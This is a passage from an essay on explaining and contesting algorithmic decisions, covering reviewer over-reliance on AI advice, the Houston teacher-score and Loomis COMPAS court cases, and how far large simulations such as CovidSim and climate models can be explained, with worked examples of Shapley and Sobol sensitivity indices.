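Over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, can be severe even without explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

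An explanation can give people a reason to agree with a decision before they have looked for a reason to disagree. Checking the explanation also takes effort, because a clinician has to work out what a highlighted area means and whether it supports the diagnosis. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, only 17 of the 409 participants whose comments the researchers coded described using explanations to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 described using them to read faster. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links over-reliance to reassuring explanations and time pressure, but it also cites a clinician study in which explanations helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

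Overall accuracy can hide the fact that an explanation makes reviewers worse at rejecting wrong advice. Suppose a convincing explanation leads them to accept 95% of right advice instead of 90%, but reject only 30% of wrong advice instead of 50%.

| | Correct decisions per 100 if the model is right in 80 | Correct decisions per 100 if the model is right in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 + 10 = 82 | 54 + 20 = 74 |
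| Convincing explanation | 76 + 6 = 82 | 57 + 12 = 69 |

A trial with the better model would find no effect on accuracy, even though reviewers caught 6 of its 20 mistakes with the explanation instead of 10 without it. If the model later got worse, reviewers would make fewer correct decisions with the explanation than without it. An organisation should therefore measure separately how often its reviewers accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

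### Designs that have helped

One approach is to ask for the reviewer's own judgement first. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people price all the apartments before they learned that a model would help. They measured how far people then moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.25, because they moved $0.1 million across a gap of $0.4 million. People who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments, probably because they had already noticed the odd layouts. This evidence is only suggestive because it compares separate experiments.

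The fourth experiment gives stronger evidence for another design, flagging unusual cases. The disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out that an apartment's layout was unusual. Ana's lender could similarly flag applications unlike those in its training data without explaining the score.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* tested showing people the case for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed less readily with doubtful advice, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve, because doubting an answer did not tell them which one was right. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites a study in which highlighting only the parts of an explanation that matched the user's own reasoning reduced over-reliance. General warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human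 acquisition* found that they reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias.

Giving reviewers feedback is harder in lending, because a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender can instead mix old applications with known errors into the reviewers' work and tell them afterwards what they missed. The explanation should also cite evidence that reviewers can check, such as the page of the bank statement that a debt figure came from.

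*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A hospital can then count how often the AI turned a correct judgement into a wrong one and how often it corrected a mistake.

### The Houston teachers

Unlike a reviewer, a person who contests a decision faces an institution that holds most of the evidence. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which compared their students' progress on tests with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software that it kept secret even from the district. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it could decline to renew a teacher's contract because of low scores.

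Teachers received a general description of the method, a guide to reading their report and a list of the students linked to them, with the share of each student's teaching that was credited to them. They could not use this material to check the calculation, and the district conceded that nobody could reproduce a score from it. The district did not audit the scores itself. The teachers' expert had much more access to the code than any teacher and also failed to reproduce the scores.

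Even finding a mistake would not have been enough to get it corrected promptly. The district said that changing one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change all the other teachers' reports. A teacher who wanted to verify her own score therefore also needed other people's data.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the union and nine teachers sued the school district. The judge, in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director, but nobody could retest the urine samples, which no longer existed. An appeals court had found this unfair. The Houston judge reasoned that the teachers likewise had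 "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores, and he let their claim that the procedure was unconstitutional go forward.

The judge did not order SAS to reveal its software. He wrote that if secret algorithms are incompatible with a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The teachers lost their other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods.

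The case never reached a final judgment on the procedure. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reported a settlement in October 2017. According to AFT, the teachers' national union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as teachers cannot independently test or challenge the scores.

### Eric Loomis

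Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting, which he denied taking part in. The report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, which rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and imposed six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

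Loomis saw his three COMPAS scores and a list of 21 questions with his answers, including that he had been arrested 12 times before. The company that made COMPAS did not reveal how the software weighted the answers. Loomis's expert testified that the judge did not know which state's population COMPAS had compared him with. The two sides disagreed about how the software used his gender.

Loomis lost in the Wisconsin Supreme Court (*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, 2016). The court reasoned that he could verify the questions and answers and could use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. The sentencing judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

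The Wisconsin court restricted how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must also carry written cautions, including that the method is secret, that it identifies high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have questioned its treatment of minorities.

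These protections are weaker than they look. If the software had counted Loomis's 12 arrests twice, his list of answers would have looked the same. A judge learns from the cautions that scores can be wrong, but not whether Loomis's score is wrong. In the dog-breed experiment described earlier, a warning alone did not help people reject the defective model.

### What lets someone win a challenge

The courts treated the two cases differently mainly because of the role the scores played in each decision. Houston had built a dismissal policy around its scores, while the Wisconsin court accepted that the COMPAS score had made little or no difference to the sentence. Loomis could also check the personal facts used in his score, whereas each teacher's score depended on data about other people.

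An attribution or a counterfactual explanation would have helped the teachers little. A teacher who learns that her students' maths results lowered her score most still can't tell whether the software used the right students' results. She needs the inputs and someone independent who can repeat the calculation. Similarly, Ana can compare her debt ratio with her own records, but she can't check the 9% default rate in her neighbourhood because it comes from other people's loans. The lender should tell her which area and period the figure covers, and let a regulator or other outside reviewer recompute it.

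The reasons must also be specific enough to investigate. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's draft rules in October 2026, gives an example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the applicant learns that the system recorded four months of relevant experience when twelve were required, they can question the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or what the employer inferred from the gap.

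User studies offer some evidence that explanations help laypeople. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports that when laypeople judged radiology reports with AI help, their majority answer matched the experts' more often if they had an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 118 people, most of them non-experts, in which counterfactual images led to better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than two kinds of heatmap.

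Neither experiment asked people to find a mistake in a decision about themselves or to plan a change that would reverse it. Trust is a poor measure of whether they can do either, since people should distrust a wrong decision. A lender could test its refusal letters directly by giving volunteers an applicant's records and a letter, with a wrong figure in half the letters, and counting how many volunteers find the error and how many report errors that aren't there. It could then ask volunteers what they would change before reapplying and run those changes through the model to see whether they reverse the refusal.

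### What accountability needs besides an explanation

Someone has to be accountable for the decision. *From Algorithm to Bedside* advises deciding, before a tool goes into use, whether that is the vendor, the institution or the clinician. In Houston, the district made the employment decisions but could not check the scores that SAS calculated. Ana's lender should name the person or office responsible for the refusal, and they should not be able to answer that the vendor's software decided.

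The responsible person needs the record of model version and inputs described earlier, plus notes of what the human reviewer looked at before deciding. Thornhill calls for these notes to be written at the time of the decision, which makes it harder to invent a justification later. The judge who sentenced Loomis said at a later hearing that the score had made no difference. A note of the intended sentence, written before the judge saw the score, would have been much better evidence.

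A reviewer must also be able to change the result. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that a clinician who is present also needs the knowledge to judge the output, time to think, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. Several of the laws described earlier provide for human review, but an employee who must clear forty files an hour, or who needs a manager's permission for each reversal, can do little meaningful review. Thornhill adds that people need protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending. For example, someone whose benefit stops during a three-month appeal may lose their home before they win.

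Finally, the institution should justify the policy itself. A perfect account of how COMPAS scored Loomis would not have shown that judges should use it in sentencing. The Wisconsin court noted that COMPAS was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, while a sentence also has to punish and deter. The Houston teachers could challenge the secrecy of their scores, but their challenge to rating teachers this way failed. Ana's lender should be able to explain why it counts a neighbourhood's default rate against people who have always repaid. It should publish that explanation so that regulators and applicants can dispute it, since the answer is the same for everyone.

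### Whether human review gives cover to a bad system

Critics object that adding a human reviewer can make a bad system easier to defend, because the institution can point to the reviewer when someone criticises the model and blame the reviewer when a decision goes wrong. This objection is well supported. Clinicians in Jabbour's trial were still misled by the biased model's advice when a heatmap showed the fault. The Houston school district argued that a teacher's score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The judge replied that, given the district's targets for removing teachers with low scores, it "beggars belief" that any hearing officer would freely disregard them.

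Defenders of human review can reply that a reviewer may know things the model doesn't. Kyle Behm, the job applicant described at the start, had reports from earlier jobs that only a human reviewer could have taken into account. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with risk scores in about 10% of cases for such reasons. Abolishing review would remove the chance to correct these cases and would not improve the model.

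Reviewing individual cases is justified, but it doesn't excuse a faulty model. If a model wrongly penalises everyone in a neighbourhood, a reviewer who sees one file at a time may never notice, so the institution has to test the model itself and withdraw it if necessary. An institution that counts review as a safeguard should also show that the review works. Suppose it adds 40 refusals with known errors to the reviewers' caseload and they catch 10. If 100 of the next 1,000 refusals they review are wrong in similar ways, they will miss about 75, and those people's records will state that a human checked the decision.

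## Whether large simulation models can be explained

The Houston teachers could not check their scores partly because the software was secret, but publishing a program doesn't make its results easy to explain. Anyone can now download CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model has 940 inputs and that the UK government relied partly on it in March and April 2020. A shopkeeper who had to close that spring could read the code today and still not learn why the model predicted what it did.

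CovidSim is a simulation model, a program that computes how a system develops from equations or rules about its parts. Climate and economic policy also rely on such models. People write most of the rules in a simulation, whereas a learning algorithm sets the numbers in a credit model. Simulations can still be hard to explain because many parts produce the result together, and what can count as an explanation depends on how the modellers combined those parts.

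### Three ways of combining parts

Climate models couple separate programs for the atmosphere, ocean, ice and land, which exchange results as they run, so each keeps reacting to the others. Suppose modellers run a climate model four times with the same greenhouse gases. They let both the ice and the clouds respond to the warming in one run, only the ice in another, only the clouds in a third, and hold both fixed in the fourth.

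| Ice | Clouds | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 1.2 °C |
| Responds | Fixed | 1.5 °C |
| Fixed | Responds | 2.0 °C |
| Responds | Responds | 3.0 °C |

Letting the ice respond adds 0.3 °C of warming if the clouds stay fixed, but 1.0 °C if they respond too, so there is no single answer to how much of the warming is due to the ice. A Shapley calculation would attribute 0.65 °C to the ice and 1.15 °C to the clouds, but that division is a convention and not something the model contains. The model can still be used to find how much warming is added by letting the ice melt when the clouds also respond, which is 1.0 °C.

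Agent-based models simulate many individuals, each following rules about whom to meet, what to buy or when to stay at home. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) gives epidemic waves, traffic jams and market movements as examples of what emerges from these decisions. The log of a run may show who infected a particular simulated person, but it can't show in the same way why an epidemic wave peaked when it did, because thousands of contacts contributed and removing almost any one would have changed little.

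Chance also affects a simulation's results. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* describes 100 runs of one strategy with identical settings but different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), and the outcomes varied. A good "why" question about such a model therefore concerns many runs, such as why the peak usually comes before week ten, or how much earlier it comes if schools stay open.

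The third way is to average several models. A global climate model can have several million lines of code and still only approximate the climate, so researchers generally agree that projections should not rely on a single model (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020, *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*). Suppose a finance ministry likewise averages two models' estimates of how many thousand jobs a rise in the minimum wage would add or remove.

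| | Jobs from extra spending | Jobs lost to higher wage costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +5 | −1 | +4 |
| Model B | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Average | +3 | −2 | +1 |

The average of +1 in the bottom row comes from giving equal weight to one model that predicts a gain and another that predicts a smaller loss. No single mechanism produces it. Because the row adds up, the ministry could easily present it as an explanation, saying that spending creates three thousand jobs and costs remove two thousand, but neither model contains an economy that works this way.

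The average may still be the best available forecast if the models' errors tend to cancel out. But it can be explained in terms of the economy only if the models agree on the explanation, for instance if both predict about +1 mainly because of extra spending. The ministry should look at the separate results before trying to explain the average.

### Whether anyone can follow the calculation

Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity Zednik adapted, also defined a stronger form called essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to people if human nature makes it impossible for them to know all of its relevant elements. In *Computer simulations in science and engineering*, Durán (2018) connects this idea to Humphreys's broader claim that, in a growing number of sciences, people are no longer the highest authority on what counts as knowledge.

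Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition doesn't settle what an element is. If the elements are large steps, such as the state of the climate at the end of each decade, a scientist can know them all and the simulation isn't opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant.

Knowing every element would not be enough either. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked each computation in a run. She may still not understand which earlier values made a later one high, or what would have happened if one of them had been different.

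He therefore calls a simulation opaque to the extent that average scientists find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. His example is the British climate model HadCM3, which predicted that global sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Knowing why is not too difficult. It requires knowing the starting state, the model's equations, and that the program solves them accurately enough. Understanding why also requires being able to work out how the predicted rise would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what would have to differ for the rise to be 0.32 metres.

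Ana's lender can answer questions like these by running altered applications through its model. Climate scientists can rerun their models too, but Beisbart replies that rerunning takes too much computing time to make the simulation transparent. He cites an estimate of about four hours of processor time for one simulated month, using a low-resolution version of HadCM3 on an older chip. At that rate, answering a single what-if question about the years 1990 to 2100 would take 5,280 hours, or 220 days. Scientists also tend to learn the direction of an effect from repeated runs, rather than its size.

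For policy, Beisbart's test is more useful than Humphreys's. A minister needs to know what would happen if a measure started a week later, which does not require following the individual arithmetic steps. Getting accurate answers to such questions easily would remove much of the difficulty, even if nobody ever followed the calculation.

### Whether an error can be traced to one part

In 2010, the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that scientists cannot say how far each component of a climate model contributes to the model's successes and failures. *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin 2023) sets out their reasons. The components interact during a run, so the output isn't a sum of separate results. Programmers also add kludges, which are local fixes that have no principled justification but make the whole model work. Kludges are hard to remove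 because later components come to depend on them.

Suppose the true average temperature somewhere is 15 °C. A model's cloud component makes its estimate 3 °C too warm, and its ocean component makes it 3 °C too cold, perhaps because developers adjusted the ocean component until the total looked right. The errors cancel, and the model gives 15 °C. If a team then repairs the cloud component perfectly, the model gives 12 °C. The repair makes the overall estimate less accurate, so the team might well undo it.

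Lenhard (2018), in *Holism, or the erosion of modularity*, argues that such tuning and kludging are to some extent inevitable in simulation and make a model's parts less separable. Early projects comparing climate models gave this pessimism some support. Their organisers hoped to attribute each model's strengths and weaknesses to its components, but a 1998 review of one, the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, conceded that the project had revealed errors nobody could explain, and later projects mostly postponed or dropped the aim.

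O'Loughlin raises three objections to Lenhard and Winsberg. First, they admit that scientists did find the source of some errors. Second, they don't make clear what would count as identifying the "extent" of a component's contribution. Third, their evidence comes from projects that compared dozens of models, so the difficulty may have come from the number of models and from knowledge scattered among many teams, not from the complexity of each model.

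He describes a case where the search succeeded. Scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research found that their model's surface temperatures were too high when they gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the change mainly to the components that produce clouds, which react to particles in the air.

A defender of Lenhard and Winsberg could reply that the clouds caused the error only in combination with everything else, and that nobody knows whether they accounted for 50% or 100% of it. O'Loughlin answers that this reply would rule out every diagnosis, whatever the evidence. The scientists also didn't need a percentage, because they wanted to know where to look for the fault.

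Lenhard and Winsberg are right about the limits of checking a model's total output. In the invented model, comparing overall temperatures could not reveal either error. But the team could find both errors by comparing the cloud component with satellite measurements of clouds and the ocean component with measurements at sea, and then correct them together. Whether errors can be traced therefore depends largely on having data about the model's parts. Climate scientists often have such data, but economists often lack it. For example, an economic model's assumption about what households expect prices to do is much harder to check against measurements than a climate model's treatment of clouds.

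### Different kinds of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency and argues that people can often get one when they can't get another. Functional transparency means knowing the rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means understanding how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency means knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data.

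Scientists can understand a simulation's rules, its code or how it runs on the hardware without understanding the other two. A climate model may appear to follow a tidy set of equations while ad hoc fixes change what it computes, so scientists who know the equations don't fully know the rules. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies, ran the same calculation in two standard software packages and found coding errors that the field had not noticed, even though the mathematics was well known. When balloons carry telescopes high into the atmosphere, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, which reading the code would not reveal.

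Edeling and colleagues exactly reproduced the CovidSim results that had influenced the government, but only on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They could not get the same results on a Linux machine and did not investigate why, because Imperial no longer supported that version. Anyone who wants to later reconstruct a decision based on a simulation therefore needs a record of the machine, the software version and the random seeds as well as the code.

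Creel also uses the distinction against the other philosophers. Humphreys emphasises that computers are too fast to follow, but Creel replies that a person can read the logs afterwards. The real obstacles are the length of the record and, as with Susan, that tracing each step doesn't show how the steps together produce the result. Against Lenhard and Winsberg, Creel argues that tracing a model's success to one component can leave the result unexplained. Ray Fair's model of American elections predicts that the party in power will win if the economy is strong. An analyst can easily trace the model's success to the economy and still not know why voters behave that way.

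### Trusting a result without understanding it

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, accept that nobody can check every step of most simulations. They argue that scientists can still be justified in believing the results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

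- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks its results against observations.
- Robustness analysis, which looks for a result that several different models share and for the common structure that produces it.
- The record of earlier successes and failures.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

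As an example of robustness, Durán and Formanek cite a comparison of two epidemic models. One simulated individual Italians in detail, and the other divided the population into cells on a map. The teams gave both models the same starting conditions, and the models matched in key variables as well as results. Durán and Formanek add that anyone who relies on a test must have reasons to trust it, and they admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

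This is a good account of why people can rely on a weather forecast. Each forecast can be checked within days, under conditions much like those of earlier forecasts, so a long record of accuracy is evidence that the next one can be trusted. The account works less well for policies that nobody has tried or a climate that nobody has observed. The model with the two errors of +3 and −3 matches every past temperature and so looks reliable. But if the cloud error grows to +5 in a warmer world while the ocean error stays at −3, the model will be 2 °C too warm just when people need it. To know whether a good record will last, scientists need some idea of why the model succeeded, which again raises the problem of tracing results to parts. Agreement between models helps only if they don't share the faulty component.

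Beisbart objects that Durán and Formanek reduce opacity to the well-known problem of verifying code that nobody can check by hand. A program can pass every verification test even though its users can't say what would change the outcome. Reliability can justify acting on a forecast, but a government that knows only that its forecast is reliable can't give people the reasons for the forecast.

### Sensitivity indices

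When scientists can afford many runs, they can measure which inputs matter without reading the code. They choose a plausible range for each uncertain input, vary all the inputs together, and divide the variance of the output (a measure of its spread) among them. The resulting shares are sensitivity indices, often called Sobol indices. For input Xᵢ and output Y, the first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

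Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output once someone knows Xᵢ. The index is the share of variance due to that input alone. The total index adds every effect that the input has in combination with others:

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

In the model Y = X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃, the three inputs are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ contributes 1 to the variance of Y. The product X₂·X₃ also has variance 1, and doubling the product multiplies its variance by four, so the variance of Y is 1 + 4 = 5.

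Now suppose someone learns X₂ but not X₃. Since X₃ averages 0, the product averages 0 whatever X₂ is, and the expected output doesn't change. The first-order index of X₂ is therefore 0, and so is that of X₃. To find the total index of X₂, suppose someone knows X₁ and X₃. The expected output is then X₁, which has a variance of 1, so T₂ = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
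| X₁ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0.8 |

An analyst who looked only at the first column might conclude that X₂ is irrelevant and fix it at 0, which would remove the product and 80% of the variance. The total indices add up to 1.8 because the index for X₂ and the index for X₃ each include their whole joint effect, whereas Shapley values would divide it between them.

The indices depend on the ranges the analyst assumed for the inputs. If the standard deviation of X₁ doubles, its variance rises to 4 and its share rises from 0.2 to 0.5, even though the model is the same. A low index may therefore mean that an input has little effect or that scientists already know its value well.

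The formulas also assume independent inputs, but inputs such as income and household size are rarely independent in real populations. Suppose X₂ and X₃ follow a bell curve and are always equal. The output is then X₁ + 2·X₂², which has a variance of 9, and knowing X₂ accounts for 8/9 of it. The first-order index of X₂ therefore rises from 0 to 0.89. X₃ has the same index, so the indices sum to more than 1.

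As Palar and colleagues note, the indices don't show the direction of an effect either. A government can use them to decide which uncertainty to reduce first, for instance by paying for better data on how quickly people isolate, but not to learn whether a higher value of an input raises or lowers the death toll.

### Emulators

Estimating these indices can take far more runs than a slow simulation allows, so scientists often use a limited number of runs to train an emulator, a fast model that imitates the simulation's outputs. *Gaussian Process Emulation for Exploring Complex Infectious Disease Models* describes an individual-based epidemic model with eight inputs. The researchers computed the sensitivity indices entirely from the emulator's predictions because running the simulation often enough would have taken too much computation.

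An emulator also makes attributions and counterfactuals practical for a single scenario. With it, users can answer what-if questions almost at once, which is the ability Beisbart finds missing. But the answers are about the emulator, and two further steps separate them from the world. For example, an attribution might assign 700 extra deaths to starting isolation a day later.

| Claim | How to check it |
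|---|---|
| The delay adds 700 deaths in the emulator | Repeat the calculation on the emulator |
| It adds about 700 deaths in the simulation | Run the simulation with and without the delay |
| It would cost about 700 lives in a real epidemic | Compare with evidence from real epidemics |

If new runs of the simulation show 900 extra deaths, the attribution described the emulator accurately but was wrong about the simulation. Even a perfect emulator gives the wrong answer about the real world if real isolation works differently from simulated isolation.

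An emulator can be accurate overall and still make the first kind of mistake. Suppose the simulation computes Y = 3·X₁ + X₂·X₃, with inputs like those in the earlier example, and the emulator can only add up separate effects. It will learn 3·X₁ and capture 90% of the variance, but attribute nothing to X₂ and X₃. When X₂ and X₃ are both 2, it misses a term equal to 4. Palar and colleagues warn that trends extracted from a flawed emulator lead people to misread the underlying relationships, and that emulators may lose accuracy outside the range of their training runs. Analysts should therefore rerun the simulation itself for the few cases on which a decision depends.

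### What the CovidSim study found

CovidSim simulates individuals who meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces. Edeling and colleagues studied how uncertainty about its inputs affects the number of deaths it predicts. Many of the 940 inputs, such as those for vaccination, played no role in the COVID-19 simulations at the time. The researchers selected 60 inputs to vary with help from the model's developers, then narrowed these to 19 through exploratory tests.

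Trying every combination of just three values for each of 19 inputs would take more than a billion runs. The researchers used a method that concentrates the runs on the inputs that seem to matter, which took 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios. Both scenarios combined closing schools and universities, isolating suspected cases, household quarantine and social distancing. They differed in the reproduction number (how many people each case infects before any measures) and in the weekly numbers of new intensive-care cases at which the closures and distancing started and stopped.

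| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly intensive-care cases that switch measures on / off | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
| Reproduction number | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Variance due to the top three inputs, each acting alone | About 50% | About 67% |
| Variance due to all 19 inputs, each acting alone | Just under 80% | About 90% |
| Relative uncertainty of deaths ÷ relative uncertainty of inputs | 3.13 | 1.99 |

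The three most influential inputs were the time between infection and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before case isolation. The first mattered mainly early in the epidemic. Inputs describing control measures and people's behaviour had more influence overall than those describing geography.

The last row compares the average relative uncertainty (standard deviation divided by the mean) of the outputs with that of the inputs. In the stricter scenario, it was 0.195 for the inputs and 0.610 for the deaths, so the model roughly tripled the relative uncertainty. For that scenario, the Imperial team's March 2020 report gave a single figure of 8,700 deaths, and the newer version of the code gives 9,500. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost twice as high, and the model gave some probability to totals five or six times the original figure.

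For a model with 940 inputs, this is a compact explanation of why the predictions vary, and a government could use it to decide what to measure first. But the indices describe a polynomial emulator that the researchers fitted to the runs, and they cover only the inputs the researchers varied. The reproduction number has no index because they fixed it within each scenario. It can still matter, and Edeling and colleagues stress that the results are very sensitive to the choice of scenario.

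The study also shows that explaining a simulation may reveal little about the world. In both scenarios, the predicted range matched the UK's recorded deaths poorly, and the simulated epidemic took off too slowly. The researchers conclude that the real epidemic must have started earlier than the Imperial report assumed. By Durán and Formanek's standard, these results give no grounds for trusting the model's death counts without further adjustment. They do less to weaken the report's main message that the country would need several measures at once. Edeling and colleagues point out that the report never claimed to forecast the deaths of the following months.

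### Understanding a climate model through its parts

*Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels at which scientists can understand a model. Instrumental understanding is knowing how well the model performs on a test. Statistical understanding is knowing how its outputs vary with its inputs, which sensitivity indices and attributions provide. Component-level understanding is being able to identify the part that makes the model succeed or fail.

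In the 1990s, researchers traced an error in several atmosphere models to the way the models represented clouds. The models implied that the ocean carried heat northward in parts of the Southern Hemisphere, where it should have flowed towards the South Pole. Researchers suspected the clouds because the models were known to differ on how clouds affect incoming and outgoing radiation. When they replaced the models' figures for this effect with observations and recalculated the heat flow, it turned towards the pole. A sensitivity index could not have identified the cause, because the fault was not in any input.

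The case is a partial answer to Lenhard and Winsberg, because the researchers made the replacement in a calculation after the runs. The corrected clouds therefore couldn't affect the ocean and then change in response. In a fully coupled model they would, and the result would be harder to interpret.

A newer case is CESM2, an American coupled climate model that warmed too much in response to greenhouse gases. Several other models of the same generation had a similar problem, and *Fixing high ECS models* (2022) describes finding the cause as no easy task. Standard comparison tests had not revealed the problem in CESM2. Researchers discovered it when they simulated the last ice age and the model became unstable. When they restored an older version of the component that handles droplets and ice particles in clouds, the model behaved as expected. This led them to incorrect settings for the concentration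 of particles, which they corrected.

O'Loughlin and colleagues recommend building neural networks for climate science with parts that people can interpret in the same way. One team built the conservation of energy and water into the layers of a network that emulates rising air and clouds. An unconstrained network was more accurate in a climate like the one in the training data, but the constrained network did better in a climate 4 °C warmer. Another network's weather forecasts became unstable in less than ten days. Its developers traced this to a mathematical component designed for flat maps, which handled the poles badly. A version designed for spheres stayed stable for up to a year.

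The paper doesn't claim that this works for everything. A model's overall response to greenhouse gases emerges from many interacting components, and it may remain impossible to explain completely. The paper suggests that science may need a further kind of understanding that deals with interactions.

### Which questions have answers

Whether someone can explain a large simulation depends on the question they ask about it.

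| Question | When it has a meaningful answer |
|---|---|
| Did this program, with these inputs, produce this figure? | The modellers kept the code, inputs, seeds and details of the machine |
| Which uncertain inputs make the forecast vary most? | The assumed ranges are realistic, and the method allows for interactions and related inputs |
| What would the model predict if one measure changed? | The modellers can afford enough runs, or have checked an emulator near that case |
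| Which component caused an error? | They can replace or switch off components and have separate data to compare them with |
| How much of the outcome is due to one component? | The components' effects add up, or the answer states what the others were doing |
| Why do several models give this average? | The models reach similar results through the same mechanism |
| Why did it happen in the real world? | Evidence from outside the model supports the mechanism as well as the total |

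The shopkeeper who asks why she had to close is mostly asking about the effect of one measure. Suppose the government's modellers run the epidemic 100 times with shops open and 100 times with them closed, leaving everything else the same. Intensive-care beds run out in 70 of the runs with shops open and 20 of the runs with them closed. She can understand that answer without reading any code, and it is less misleading than a single forecast, which might have shown demand staying just below the number of beds in both cases.

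She can also ask how many people the modellers assumed catch the disease in shops, and whether anyone had measured this. If nobody had, the government should say so and give the results for a higher and a lower figure. The ministers who made the decision should answer whether a fall from 70 to 20 justifies closing her shop.
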